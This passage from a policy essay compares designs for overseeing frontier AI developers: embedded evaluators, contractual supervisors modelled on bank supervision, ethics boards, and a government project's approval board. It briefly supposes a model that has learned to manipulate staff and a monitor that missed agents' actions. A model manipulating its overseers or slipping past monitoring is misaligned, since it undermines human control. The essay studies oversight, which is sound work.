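Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor over a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance which step comes next. If necessary, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. Supervisors use the mild steps far more often, and these work because the bank believes the severe ones could follow.

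Even a supervisor with strong powers might not use them fully. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers against the bank, but never the most drastic. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue takeover by its rival UBS. FINMA said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors conclude that a supervisor must use its powers, not merely hold them. But FINMA may have held back for a good reason, since withdrawing a global bank's licence can cause the panic that a regulator wants to prevent. Stopping one training run for a month would do much less damage, so an AI supervisor should find it easier. An AI supervisor whose only serious power was to shut down the whole developer would be closer to FINMA's position.

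Bank supervision also rests on law, since nobody may run a bank without a licence. Rosenbacke and his co-authors reply that it began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that settled payments between them. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings and could suspend or expel it.

Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. An AI developer that left a supervision scheme would lose little unless somebody made membership valuable. The researchers therefore want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers. This may be hard to arrange, because the largest cloud companies own stakes in frontier developers or build frontier models themselves.

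### What the contract still has to settle

Rosenbacke and his co-authors call their proposal a start and list the rules it still needs. The contract would have to define what evidence justifies a stop and how long the stop lasts. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop that only the independent body could extend. The developer would have a fast right of appeal, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to publish their name and reasons. The supervisor would also record decisions not to act, so somebody could review them.

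Supervisors would serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job with the developer. These rules would make them more accountable but do less to address the shortage of expertise. Many of the people who can judge a frontier training run have worked for a developer or will later, and supervisors would still need the developer's help to interpret what they saw.

The design of the independent body at the top of the ladder needs more work than that of the supervisor. An appendix to the paper proposes that the body have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and that only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Developers could not hold seats, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of the body's funding. These are good protections, but the appendix does not settle who would appoint the first members.

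The appendix also describes a body with a much smaller job. It would judge whether developers' published answers about who controls their decisions were adequate, but it would not evaluate models or stop anything. Elsewhere in the paper, the same body decides whether to extend a stop on a training run. To do that well, it would need technical staff and powers that the appendix does not give it.

The 20 per cent limit means the body needs at least five contributors. If five developers paid equal shares and one left in protest at a refusal, the other four could supply at most 80 per cent of the budget. Pension funds and other asset owners would contribute too and could fill the gap, but many of them own shares in the developers.

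The stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that no company had to slow down alone. This would make signing less risky, but a few holdouts could delay the scheme.

### A board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI and runs it as a single project. She takes no position on whether it should. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to a board of experts at four checkpoints:

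1. before pretraining
2. after pretraining, before any later training
3. before the project uses the model internally
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. This approval right covers early and internal decisions. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as adopting a new evaluation technique.

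The team has to show that the risk is below a limit set by the board. If the team cannot, the work stops, even if the only problem is that nobody knows how to prove it. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses. A board that applied this standard strictly might block progress for years, which would be a serious loss if the models are harmless.

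Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, without the board's approval, through a designated colleague. The project would keep this colleague away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt alone. This order would go through the designated colleague too, because the data centre would have no outside network connection.

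The president could halt the project but would have no formal power to approve a step the board had refused. The president would still have a lot of influence over the board through appointments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment rules of two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At both, the president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. For the Safety Board, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates.

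Hastings-Woodhouse does not set out rules for removing members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statute allows the president to dismiss a commissioner only for cause. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, members of an AI board probably could not rely on such a clause. The president would also be in charge of the project the board was supposed to restrain, so the developer and the state would be the same party.

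How votes are counted then matters. Suppose that approval requires a two-thirds majority, and a training run falls short with a 3–2 vote in favour. The president dismisses the two members who voted against. If approval requires two-thirds of the members present, the remaining three can now approve the run. If it requires two-thirds of all five seats, four votes are needed, so the president needs the Senate to confirm at least one new member. The party limit also means that the four could not all belong to the president's party.

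Qualified members would be harder to find than in nuclear safety, because people disagree about what counts as expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests looking to organisations such as CAISI, METR and Redwood Research for members. METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a few small organisations might supply most of the approvers.

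She would limit the board to questions of technical safety and leave strategy to others, to keep the board from becoming too powerful. She admits the two overlap, since members who fear a rival country will overtake the project may accept more risk.

### One refusal under each design

Suppose a developer plans to start a large reinforcement learning run on 1 March. On 15 February, outside reviewers conclude that the developer's monitoring system missed some of the AI agents' actions in an earlier run. The developer replies that the reviewers misread the logs and that it has fixed the only real fault. The reviewers still want the developer to delay the run.

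If the reviewers are embedded evaluators on the terms that Anthropic or OpenAI now offers, the developer decides whether to go ahead with the run. It can start the run on 1 March, and the reviewers can publish their findings, perhaps after the run has finished.

A binding ethics board would need the power to call its own meeting within the two weeks. If it refused the run, the developer's directors might have the right to overrule it. If they had no such right, the developer would have to wait, or break the contract and pay damages.

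In Rosenbacke and his co-authors' design, the independent body makes the final decision unless an appeal goes elsewhere, but it might not decide in time. They leave the time limits blank. If the senior person had three days to respond, the board a week and the independent body two weeks, the process would end on 11 March, ten days after the run began. An emergency stop would solve this problem only if it lasted until the independent body had decided.

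The dispute about the logs would also help the developer under this design, because the supervisor needs evidence to justify a stop. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the same dispute would count against the run, because the team would not get its supermajority if two of the five board members were unsure whom to believe. She sets no deadline for the board, so it could delay the run until someone settled the facts.

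Rosenbacke and his co-authors accept that a developer's contract with its supervisor "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing an expensive stop to a run can end the contract, restructure or move the work to another country. They say the contract should deal with these possibilities but do not draft the terms.

A notice period would help if existing stops stayed in force until it ended. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, it must give three months' notice, and leaving the scheme costs another $200 million in legal fees and lost business. Leaving would then cost $500 million in total, so the developer would do better to leave than to accept a refusal that cost it more than that. In the earlier replacement example, which used the same monthly and fixed costs, replacing an approver with a protected term became worthwhile only when a refusal cost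 about $2.7 billion. A protected term adds little if leaving the scheme costs the developer much less than replacing the approver.

In the government project, the board's authority would come from an act of Congress, so there would be no contract to end. A president who wanted the training run to go ahead could try to replace board members, persuade Congress to change the act, or move the work to a programme the act did not cover.

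Rosenbacke and his co-authors conclude that only a statute, with licences and sanctions, would bind an unwilling developer. In the United States, a federal statute would prevent the developer from withdrawing, but the president could again dismiss the approver.

### The designs against the five tests

"Pass" in the table means the developer does not control the matter, "part" means it has some control, and "fail" means it has most or all of it. "Open" means the design or the published terms do not settle the question. For the government project, the tests apply to the president, who would run it. The ethics board is the most independent version that Schuett and his co-authors describe.

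| Design | Appointment | Pay | Removal | Information | Changing or ending the right | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ethics board | Part: the board picks later members | Part: company money, paid in advance through a trust | Pass: only for cause | Part: much of it comes from the company | Part: secure only while the contract lasts | Yes, if the contract grants it |
| METR at Anthropic | Fail: Anthropic chose METR | Pass, if METR uses its own money | Fail: Anthropic can presumably end the access | Part: near-employee access | Fail: Anthropic sets the terms | No |
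| OpenAI's four assessors | Fail: OpenAI chose them | Open | Fail: short pilots | Part: agreed topics and approved staff | Fail: OpenAI need not renew | No |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Open | Open | Open | Open | Fail: the accord is voluntary | No |
| Contractual supervisor | Open | Pass: common fund | Pass: the developer cannot dismiss | Part: employee access, but needs the developer's help | Fail: the developer can withdraw | Yes, for three listed actions |
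| Government project's board | Part: the president nominates, the Senate confirms | Open | Fail: probably at will | Pass: same access as on-site contractors | Pass: takes an act of Congress | Yes, its consent is required |
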